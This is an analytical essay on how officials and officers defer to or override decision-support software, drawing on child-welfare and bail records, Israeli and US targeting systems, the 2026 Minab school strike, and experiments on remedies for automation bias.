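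It is unclear whether the model contributed to the war scare of 1983 or only put a number on fears its readers already had. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in central Europe on higher alert that November during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The advisory board believed that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, while some historians, such as Simon Miles, argue that later accounts exaggerate the danger. Neither view depends on the model. Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm, including new American missiles about to arrive in Europe, and no public record links a particular Soviet decision to the score. The score of 45 also dates from the year after the exercise.

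### Which decisions leave a file

These cases are known because they ended badly or nearly did. Suppose crews follow their software in 1,000 engagements and it is wrong in two. Investigators will examine those two and find that both crews trusted the software. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that deference caused the accidents, without learning that crews also deferred in the 998 engagements that went well. Patriot's nine apparent successes against Iraqi missiles received far less study than its three failures.

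The known nuclear alarm cases are skewed the other way, toward officers who disbelieved a false warning, partly because a different decision might have left no survivors to record it. Officers have also disbelieved true warnings. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, a US radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the call was expecting American bombers and told the operators not to worry. Like Petrov, he had a plausible reason to dismiss the warning.

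Few counts of ordinary decisions exist. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that NORAD had held about 3,700 routine evaluations of possible missile launches in 18 months, and nearly 150 that were more serious. Officers dismissed or resolved almost all of them without raising the alert. This suggests that disbelieving an alarm was part of the job, and that the famous cases are a poor guide to how often officers did it. But no real attack occurred in those months, so the count cannot show whether officers would have recognised one.

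Hindsight also affects how inquiries explain a decision. The senior officers who reviewed the Vincennes investigation disagreed about which error mattered most. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had determined the decision, because the aircraft would still have been approaching and unidentified. They had the same tapes and testimony, but neither could rerun the last minute with a correct altitude report, as an experimenter could.

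This case is better documented than most. Before the investigation, Crowe announced that the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when they fired. The tapes show that the airliner passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

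## Records from courts, welfare offices and targeting cells

Unlike accident inquiries, some civilian offices' logs cover every software recommendation and what the official then did. Researchers can use these logs to calculate override rates and, with more work, find out whether the overrides helped. Armed forces have published almost nothing comparable, so the evidence on targeting comes mostly from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists.

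### Child-welfare scores corrupted by a fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the likelihood that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, or that someone will report the family again. When the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case without an investigation.

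A fault then corrupted some of the scores. Database queries for a family's history sometimes returned zeros, so workers saw a different score from the one correct data would have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. The fault allowed a rare test, since researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real cases.

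The workers took the software into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that correct data would have marked as mandatory. They also overrode many flags, closing 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of those flagged by mistake. The 34% includes the mistaken flags, so the difference in closure rates between correct and mistaken flags must be more than nine points.

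Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When displayed scores were too high, a similarly clear pattern appeared only at the top of the scale.

Overriding a corrupted score is useful only if the decision matches the family's actual need. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what social workers decided after visiting families. In the same 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, but for 15% of the others. This supports the call workers' choices, although a social worker's decision is also a judgement, and nobody visited the families whose reports the call workers had closed.

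De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers could often identify a wrong score. A simpler explanation is that the workers may have given some weight in every case to what the caller had said and what the family's records showed. Because that information was correct, their decisions would follow the correct score more closely than the displayed one, even if they never suspected an error. The workers apparently did not discover the fault, and the researchers think they might have noticed it if the software had displayed the data behind each score. People can therefore correct many of a machine's individual errors without realising that the machine is broken.

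Skitka's students also had accurate instruments beside an unreliable aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The call workers, by contrast, had time to look at the records, were deciding about real children, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The same doubt applies to analysts who have only worked from a machine's list of targets.

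### Bail judges and their overrides

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a statistical tool scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, much more often when it recommended detention:

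| Officials | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Call workers | Investigate (all flagged cases) | 34% |
| Call workers | Investigate (flagged by mistake) | 43% |
| Bail judges | Release | about 12% |
| Bail judges | Detain | more than 50% |

It is hard to tell whether the judges' overrides helped, because no one can observe how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released. Judges also differ in strictness, and a simple comparison of misconduct rates would favour those who detained the most people, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime on the street.

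Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that differences in strictness would not skew the results. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those low-scoring defendants had been jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

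Suppose the strictest judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 14% misbehave. On that trend, 16% would misbehave if the court released them all. A judge who released the same number of people overall, but chose them differently and had a misconduct rate of 18%, would have done two percentage points worse than the tool. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

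The researchers found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, like operators B and C in the earlier example of 100 cases. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. After a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges were also more likely to detain other, low-risk people. The attack on the Stark may have affected naval officers in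 the same way.

These results can be reconciled with those from Allegheny County because the two studies tested different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people resist a score that was miscalculated because of a fault, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether people improve on a correctly calculated score. The same officials could do the first but not the second. The judges also had less independent information than the call workers. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

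The bail result may not hold for other tools. In a randomised trial of a different pretrial tool, replacing the judge with its score made decisions less accurate. The city's bail law also gave judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A targeting officer has to weigh the military value of a strike against the likely harm to civilians, so an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may be right by the other.

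### Stereotypes, elections and blame

People may also follow a machine only when it tells them what they already believe. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested what they call "selective adherence" in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants in one experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

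The same experiments found no automation bias, meaning that people did not follow an algorithm more than an expert. As with the Israeli strike experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, this comparison cannot show whether people followed both too much.

Court records also support the theory that people defer partly to avoid blame. Albright compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

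An election changes how much blame a judge can expect for a mistake, even though the tool stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed. This is probably because voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but will never hear about a jailed one who would have behaved well. In an armed force, whether a mistake becomes visible depends partly on whether anyone investigates the strike.

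### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about soldiers approving a machine's targets come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with the targeting software, also called Lavender. They said that the army relied almost completely on the software in the first weeks of the war, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

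One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Longreads (2024) quotes this source as describing about 20 seconds spent on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The 20-second figure is one person's description of a habit, not a measured average. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the claims and credited them to +972 and Local Call, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

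Lavender marks people, while the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings to bomb. An earlier +972 report, summarised by The Conversation, said the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". According to +972, a third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

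The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but disputed the description of their work. It said the output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was entitled to attack. These statements do not directly contradict the sources, because a recommendation that needs an officer's approval is formally advisory even if he approves it after 20 seconds. The disagreement is about how closely officers examine the recommendations, and neither side has published records showing this.

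According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them, so an officer could do it perfectly and still let nearly all the errors through.

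The officers may have worked quickly because their commanders did not ask for a more thorough review. The same article reports that the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues call such cases misuse of the software, not automation bias. The army also chose how many officers to assign. A hundred officers working eight hours a day for a week could have spent about nine minutes on each of the 37,000 names, though they would have had to leave other work.

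Later reporting focused more on what commanders allowed. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. An officer could spend an hour correctly identifying a target and still have permission under the order to approve a strike that killed a family. More careful checking would reduce mistaken identifications but not the deaths that the order permitted, so civilian deaths cannot show how much officers deferred to the software.

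### Maven and 45 seconds a target

The US military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data sources and lets staff select targets, plan strikes and follow operations in one place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A US Army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This widely repeated figure is one user's estimate and does not include how many of the targets were right.

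At 80 targets an hour, a single approver has 45 seconds for each, and at 30 an hour he has two minutes:

$$\text{seconds per target}=\frac{3600\times\text{number of approvers}}{\text{targets per hour}}$$

In 45 seconds, a reviewer can compare a label with an image on the same screen. He probably cannot telephone the analyst who wrote the file or search a second database, so if a target needed checks like these, somebody else had to do them.

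But a 45-second check with the software may be no less careful than a two-minute check without it. Suppose the officer used to spend 90 seconds opening separate programs and copying coordinates, and 30 seconds judging the target. If Maven removes the clerical work, he can spend all 45 seconds on judgement, 15 more than before. An observer would need to know how he uses the time to tell whether he has become less careful.

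An observer would also need to see the earlier stages, because the time the final approver spends on each target doesn't show how much checking came before. Suppose two targeting cells each receive 1,000 proposed targets, of which 100 are wrong. In both, the final approver spends 45 seconds on each target and catches 10% of the wrong ones. In the first cell, analysts have already spent half an hour on each proposal and removed 90 of the wrong ones, so the approver catches one of the remaining 10 and nine get through. In the second cell, nobody checks the proposals before the approver, and 90 wrong targets get through.

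The United States used Maven on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person would need 12.5 hours to approve 1,000 targets at 80 an hour, or about 33 hours at 30 an hour. These figures only illustrate the scale, since many people worked on the list and they began before the war. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff could prepare lists of proposed targets in several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts.

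The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and rank targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information but that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when. The participants in Rovira's command-post experiment also had final authority, and wrong rankings still misled them, so Cooper's statement doesn't establish whether his staff used the software carefully.

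### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

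The Pentagon has not published the result of the investigation into the Iran school strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the main report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still under way, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

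The only official body to publish findings is a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". That finding concerns the duty to verify, which applies whether or not the attacker uses AI.

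The claims about AI come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The Los Angeles Times published their account, and Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express credit the same details to Bloomberg, so the three articles amount to one source. The officials described a series of preventable failures:

- The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch and play markings by 2018.
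- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the database used for targeting.
- The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise the targets.
- Cuts had reduced Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.
- Some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

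It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often develop their own understanding of what such tools will do.

None of this shows that an AI system chose the school. The false classification was years old and came from the military's own database, so staff reading a printed copy would have seen the same error. After somebody entered the site into Maven, it became one of the recommended targets for the first day, but the officials did not make clear whether software or a person moved it up the list.

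The account does not establish automation bias either. If people failed to question the target because Maven raised no alert, their mistake would resemble an omission error. But Maven may never have had a function that checked for stale records. In that case, they misunderstood what the software did, and the remedy would be to explain it to them. The strict definition also depends on what evidence they could reach. The analyst's note was in another system, but even commercial satellite images showed the walls and the pitch. It is not publicly known whether the people who approved the target looked at a recent image or had time to.

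The other failures might have been enough by themselves. A slower schedule could have given someone time to look again. A civilian-harm review could have led someone to ask about a school, though the officials weren't sure it would have. With one event and several failures, nobody can calculate how much each contributed, but an investigator could find out whether other targets on the list had similar errors and whether people caught them.

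After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Personnel who expected such warnings before the strike will now have better reason to expect them, and may check less when Maven raises no flag. The Pentagon therefore needs to know how many stale records the new functions miss.

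### Records that would show how well people check

A log of overrides is the easiest record to keep, because the software can store each recommendation and the officer's response. But a log of only the last stage can mislead. In the two imaginary cells, the approver in the safer cell rejected one target in 910, while the approver in the more dangerous cell rejected 10 in 1,000 and would appear more careful. The log has to cover every stage, including the targets that analysts removed before the approver saw them.

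The log should also record what each person opened and for how long. An officer who spends 45 seconds on the satellite image has made a different decision from one who spends that time reading the label, even if both press "approve". The log would not show what an officer took in, but it could show that he never opened the image.

Error rates are harder to establish, for much the same reason as in the bail courts. An army may learn what was in a building it destroyed, but seldom what was in one it decided not to strike. It is also more likely to investigate a strike that killed children than one that hit an empty warehouse. It could get a fairer estimate by randomly sampling approved and refused targets and having analysts who don't know the original decisions examine them with fresh evidence. If it assigned similar targets to officers at random, it could also compare strict officers with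 lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges.

A tester who planted false targets would not have to wait for evidence, because she would already know the right answer. She would insert invented files into the queue, such as one for a school with an old military classification, and remove them before anyone could fire. If an approver rejected 4 of 40 such files, his detection rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24%. The files would test the approver if inserted at the final stage, or the whole process if inserted at the beginning. To separate deference to the machine from ordinary carelessness, she could give matched officers the same files without the machine's recommendation.

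The false files must resemble the errors the system makes. An approver may reject a hospital with a red cross on its roof but miss a school whose record is nine years out of date. The tester would also have to score decisions on genuine targets, because an officer who rejected every file would catch all the false ones.

A simpler audit of the first day of the Iran war is possible without testing anyone. The Pentagon has the list of more than 1,000 targets, the intelligence records behind them and satellite images from before the strikes. Analysts could draw 200 targets at random and compare each record with the latest image available at the time. If they found no other outdated classification, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%, and the error at Minab would look unusual. If they found ten, about 5% of the list may have been wrong, and they could learn from the logs whether anyone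 had noticed.

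## Tests of measures meant to make people check the machine

Planted files and audits could show an armed force how many of its software's mistakes its officers miss, but not how to reduce that number. Researchers have tested several remedies, each of which can change how often people accept right advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice. For example, if software is right 90 times in 100 and a stern warning makes officers reject an extra 10% of right and wrong recommendations alike, they will reject nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one in every 100.

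### Accountability and payment

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on whether people make fewer errors with an automated aid when they must answer for their accuracy. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites it as evidence that accountability improves performance. But in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with, so the result doesn't show that a commander could produce the same habit by ordering it.

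Paying people to be accurate has also had disappointing results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. Most of the AI's advice was wrong, yet access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without payment, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have gone wrong on questions they would have got right alone. The researchers expected payment to weaken the AI's influence, but the three studies that tested this found no significant reduction. The payments were small, though, and an officer who might kill the wrong person has a much stronger reason to be careful.

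An "I don't know" option matters in targeting too, because an officer can send a doubtful target back for more evidence. If his screen offers only "approve" and "reject", he may approve a target he would otherwise have sent back.

### Training with real failures

Training can let people see a machine fail instead of only telling them that it can. In one experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Those who had seen the software fail during training looked up more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses. The people who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis.

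In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined a different failure, missed alarms. Some of their 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others learned only that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors, but they checked the software's diagnoses no more than the others did and made as many commission errors. With so few participants, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that experiencing one kind of failure protects people mainly against that kind.

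*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems right if it means that they cannot eliminate the bias, but too pessimistic if it means that they have no effect, because Skitka's warning reduced her students' commission errors.

The planted files described earlier could therefore serve as training as well as a test, if officers learned afterwards which ones they had missed. The exercise would also have to include threats that the software missed. Otherwise officers might become good at rejecting false targets but still assume there is no threat when the software gives no alert.

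### Reminders and confidence displays

A reminder costs less than training, but people can learn to ignore it. Kahn and colleagues also discuss Tesla's driver-assistance software in their paper on Patriot and Aegis. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. The investigation doesn't prove that the update failed, and driving a car differs from approving a recommendation. But a driver can pay attention for a second after an alert and then stop again.

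A display of the machine's confidence can show people which cases to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display with pilots facing simulated icing. Pilots who saw continual updates of the machine's confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

### Explanations

Designers often hope that explanations will help people spot bad reasoning and reject advice based on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 online participants, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. In most earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than the people, so nobody could tell whether explanations helped people correct it or merely persuaded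 them to copy it.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, scored 88%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hide this because the two effects offset each other. For example, if an AI is right in 84 cases out of 100, and an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point in those cases and lowers it by five points in the other 16, average accuracy barely changes.

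The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious to most people.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because when they doubted the AI they still had to find the right answer themselves.

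More recent experiments have found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials. With a richer interface, people followed 77.4% of its correct advice, up from 67.8%, but rejected 35.4% of its wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Over 100 trials, people with the richer interface would follow about seven more correct recommendations and about two more wrong ones. The richer interface would do more harm than good if following a wrong recommendation were more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

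Across all the interfaces, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If they had picked trials to override at random, three quarters of the overrides would have rejected correct advice, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on its form. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while showing sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Readers can check a source, whereas written reasoning may only give them another reason to agree. The date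 of the satellite image behind a target could be more useful to an officer than a fluent account of why the target is military. The extra detail in the Israeli strike experiments might have helped participants check the recommendation or only encouraged them to agree with it.

### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely study each explanation and form a general idea of how good the AI is, so they tested designs that interrupt this habit. The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

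The researchers compared three designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with the interrupting designs and 64% of the time with the ordinary ones. The table gives the share of answers that were correct. Its first row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

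| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Interrupting designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (75% of cases) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| AI wrong (25% of cases) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **All cases** | **42%** | **56%** | **57%** |

The interrupting designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing wrong advice. They also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, which is why the overall score hardly changed. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a weapon that might fire on a friendly aircraft but not for a system that sorts routine reports.

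The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is the best of them. Its conditions were also very different from those in a command post. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2.50 and offered a $3 bonus only to the top scorer in each batch. It is hard to know how trained staff would respond to the same designs because, as Romeo and Conti noted, there is so little research on modern workplaces.

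Participants tended to perform best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. An armed force that chose its software based on operators' preferences might therefore choose the version that lets the most errors through. The benefit may also depend on the user. When participants had to choose both an ingredient to replace and its best replacement, only those who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly when the AI was wrong. On the easier step of finding the ingredient, they and the participants who enjoy such thought less improved by similar amounts.

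These designs also take time. The air-defence officer with about a minute to decide would lose half of it to a 30-second wait. He could study the radar during the wait, but only if the display showed him the raw data then.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes a much larger experiment that tested whether a chatbot could reduce ordinary human biases, so it does not show whether people catch a machine's mistakes. In August 2025 the team gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States four decisions to make. Some had no chatbot, some could consult one, and some had to consult one before answering. A fourth group had to consult a "reflective" version, which withheld answers and encouraged people to think the problem through.

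In one scenario, people had paid either a small or a large non-refundable fee for a hotel meeting room, then found a better room in a library. Without a chatbot, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid the large fee. Among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The reflective version did not significantly change the gap. In a scenario with a factual answer, people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot did much better than people without a chatbot because it gave them the answer, while the reflective group did barely better.

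The compulsory chatbot had a worse effect when people chose a magazine subscription. It seems to have pushed them towards the more expensive options, and it sometimes correctly identified a sales trick but then recommended the option the trick was meant to sell. So making people read advice moved them towards it, whether the advice was good or bad. Encouraging them to reflect did little when they had no new information.

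Many people also dropped out. In the control group, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of the reflective group. If the less patient people left, the remaining groups were no longer alike, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Officers who dislike an extra step cannot drop out as participants did, but they can click through it without thinking.

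### What official rules require

Rules on military AI call for some of the same remedies. Readers can judge each rule by whether it gives the person who approves a target the time to check it, information that did not come through the software, and the authority to refuse.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Its measures include training users of military AI to mitigate automation bias, but it is not legally binding. Good training could teach officers what evidence to look for, but it would not give them the time to find it or the power to stop a strike. A state could also comply by giving officers a lecture, although the plant experiments suggest that they need practice with failures. The West Point cadets did well, but nobody knows whether their training was the cause.

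The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have so far produced a draft text, are mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Software that leaves the decision to an officer is outside that main subject, so an army could accept limits on autonomous weapons and still give an officer 45 seconds to approve each target on a machine's list.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo written after the US military began using such systems in Iran, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They say policymakers have neglected this software because they assume it preserves human judgement. The directive therefore does not guarantee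 that the person approving the software's recommendations will have time, information or the authority to refuse.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to make a named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. Operators would also have to review each target carefully at every stage, and the software would have to keep a readable record of its reasoning.

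Review at every stage is the most promising of these measures, because it could catch errors before a hurried final approver sees them. But the word "carefully" sets no minimum time, and reviewers who all consult the same faulty database will agree with one another. The experiments give less reason for confidence in the other two measures, since accountability has produced mixed results and written reasoning can make wrong advice more persuasive. A record of the software's reasoning might still help investigators afterwards if it is accurate, but in Tao's nuclear experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations often omitted the AI assessment that had apparently swayed it.

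Congress took a different approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Better testing should reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but it doesn't help an officer recognise those that remain, and he may check less if he knows that the software has passed.

### Why a signature is not enough

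Many policies simply require a human in the loop. A 2024 White House framework, for example, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. He also notes that whether someone counts as in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but is only supervising if the task is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", which the military would establish at several stages of a system's development and use.

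A required signature can meet the standard of keeping a human in the loop even if the officer lacks time to check each target properly. Suppose software sends him 400 targets in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes three minutes. He can properly check only 160, but he can sign all 400 by spending 72 seconds on each. To give him enough time, a rule would have to limit the number of targets, add officers, or let unchecked targets wait.

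Signing also gives the approver no new information. If the form displays only what the software took from its database, he could read every word and still approve a school as a target because the database lists it as a military site. To catch the error, he would need a recent image or access to another analyst's notes, and a reason to open them.

Authority is harder to write into a rule, because an officer may have it on paper but not in practice. If he can approve with one click but must explain each refusal to a superior who wants more targets, he will probably refuse less often. An organisation can also decide to believe a machine regardless of what its staff tell it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence against the system, the organisation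 preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of them had stolen money.

A signature establishes whom to blame. If the officer who signed had 72 seconds, no recent image and no practical way to refuse, he would be close to what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system he had little control over.

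## Machine advice in decisions to go to war

Scholars call a state's decision to start a war or a military intervention the *resort to force*. Officers who approve targets act after someone else has made that decision. Researchers cannot run an experiment on a real cabinet choosing between war and peace, so the debate about machines in such decisions relies on argument, history and studies of other people.

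In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) thought it inevitable that governments would use machine learning in decisions to go to war. They expected that it could make these decisions more accurate but also harm the states that used it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces the second of two collections of articles that the two political scientists have edited on the subject, with funding from Australia's defence department. Nearly all the articles are arguments about what might happen.

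### Machines that act and machines that advise

Erskine and Miller describe two routes by which AI could affect the resort to force. In *automated self-defence*, a machine starts a war by acting without waiting for a person. For example, two navies' underwater drones might attack each other, or a program might respond to a cyberattack with a damaging one of its own. In the other, a decision-support system advises the people who decide whether to use force.

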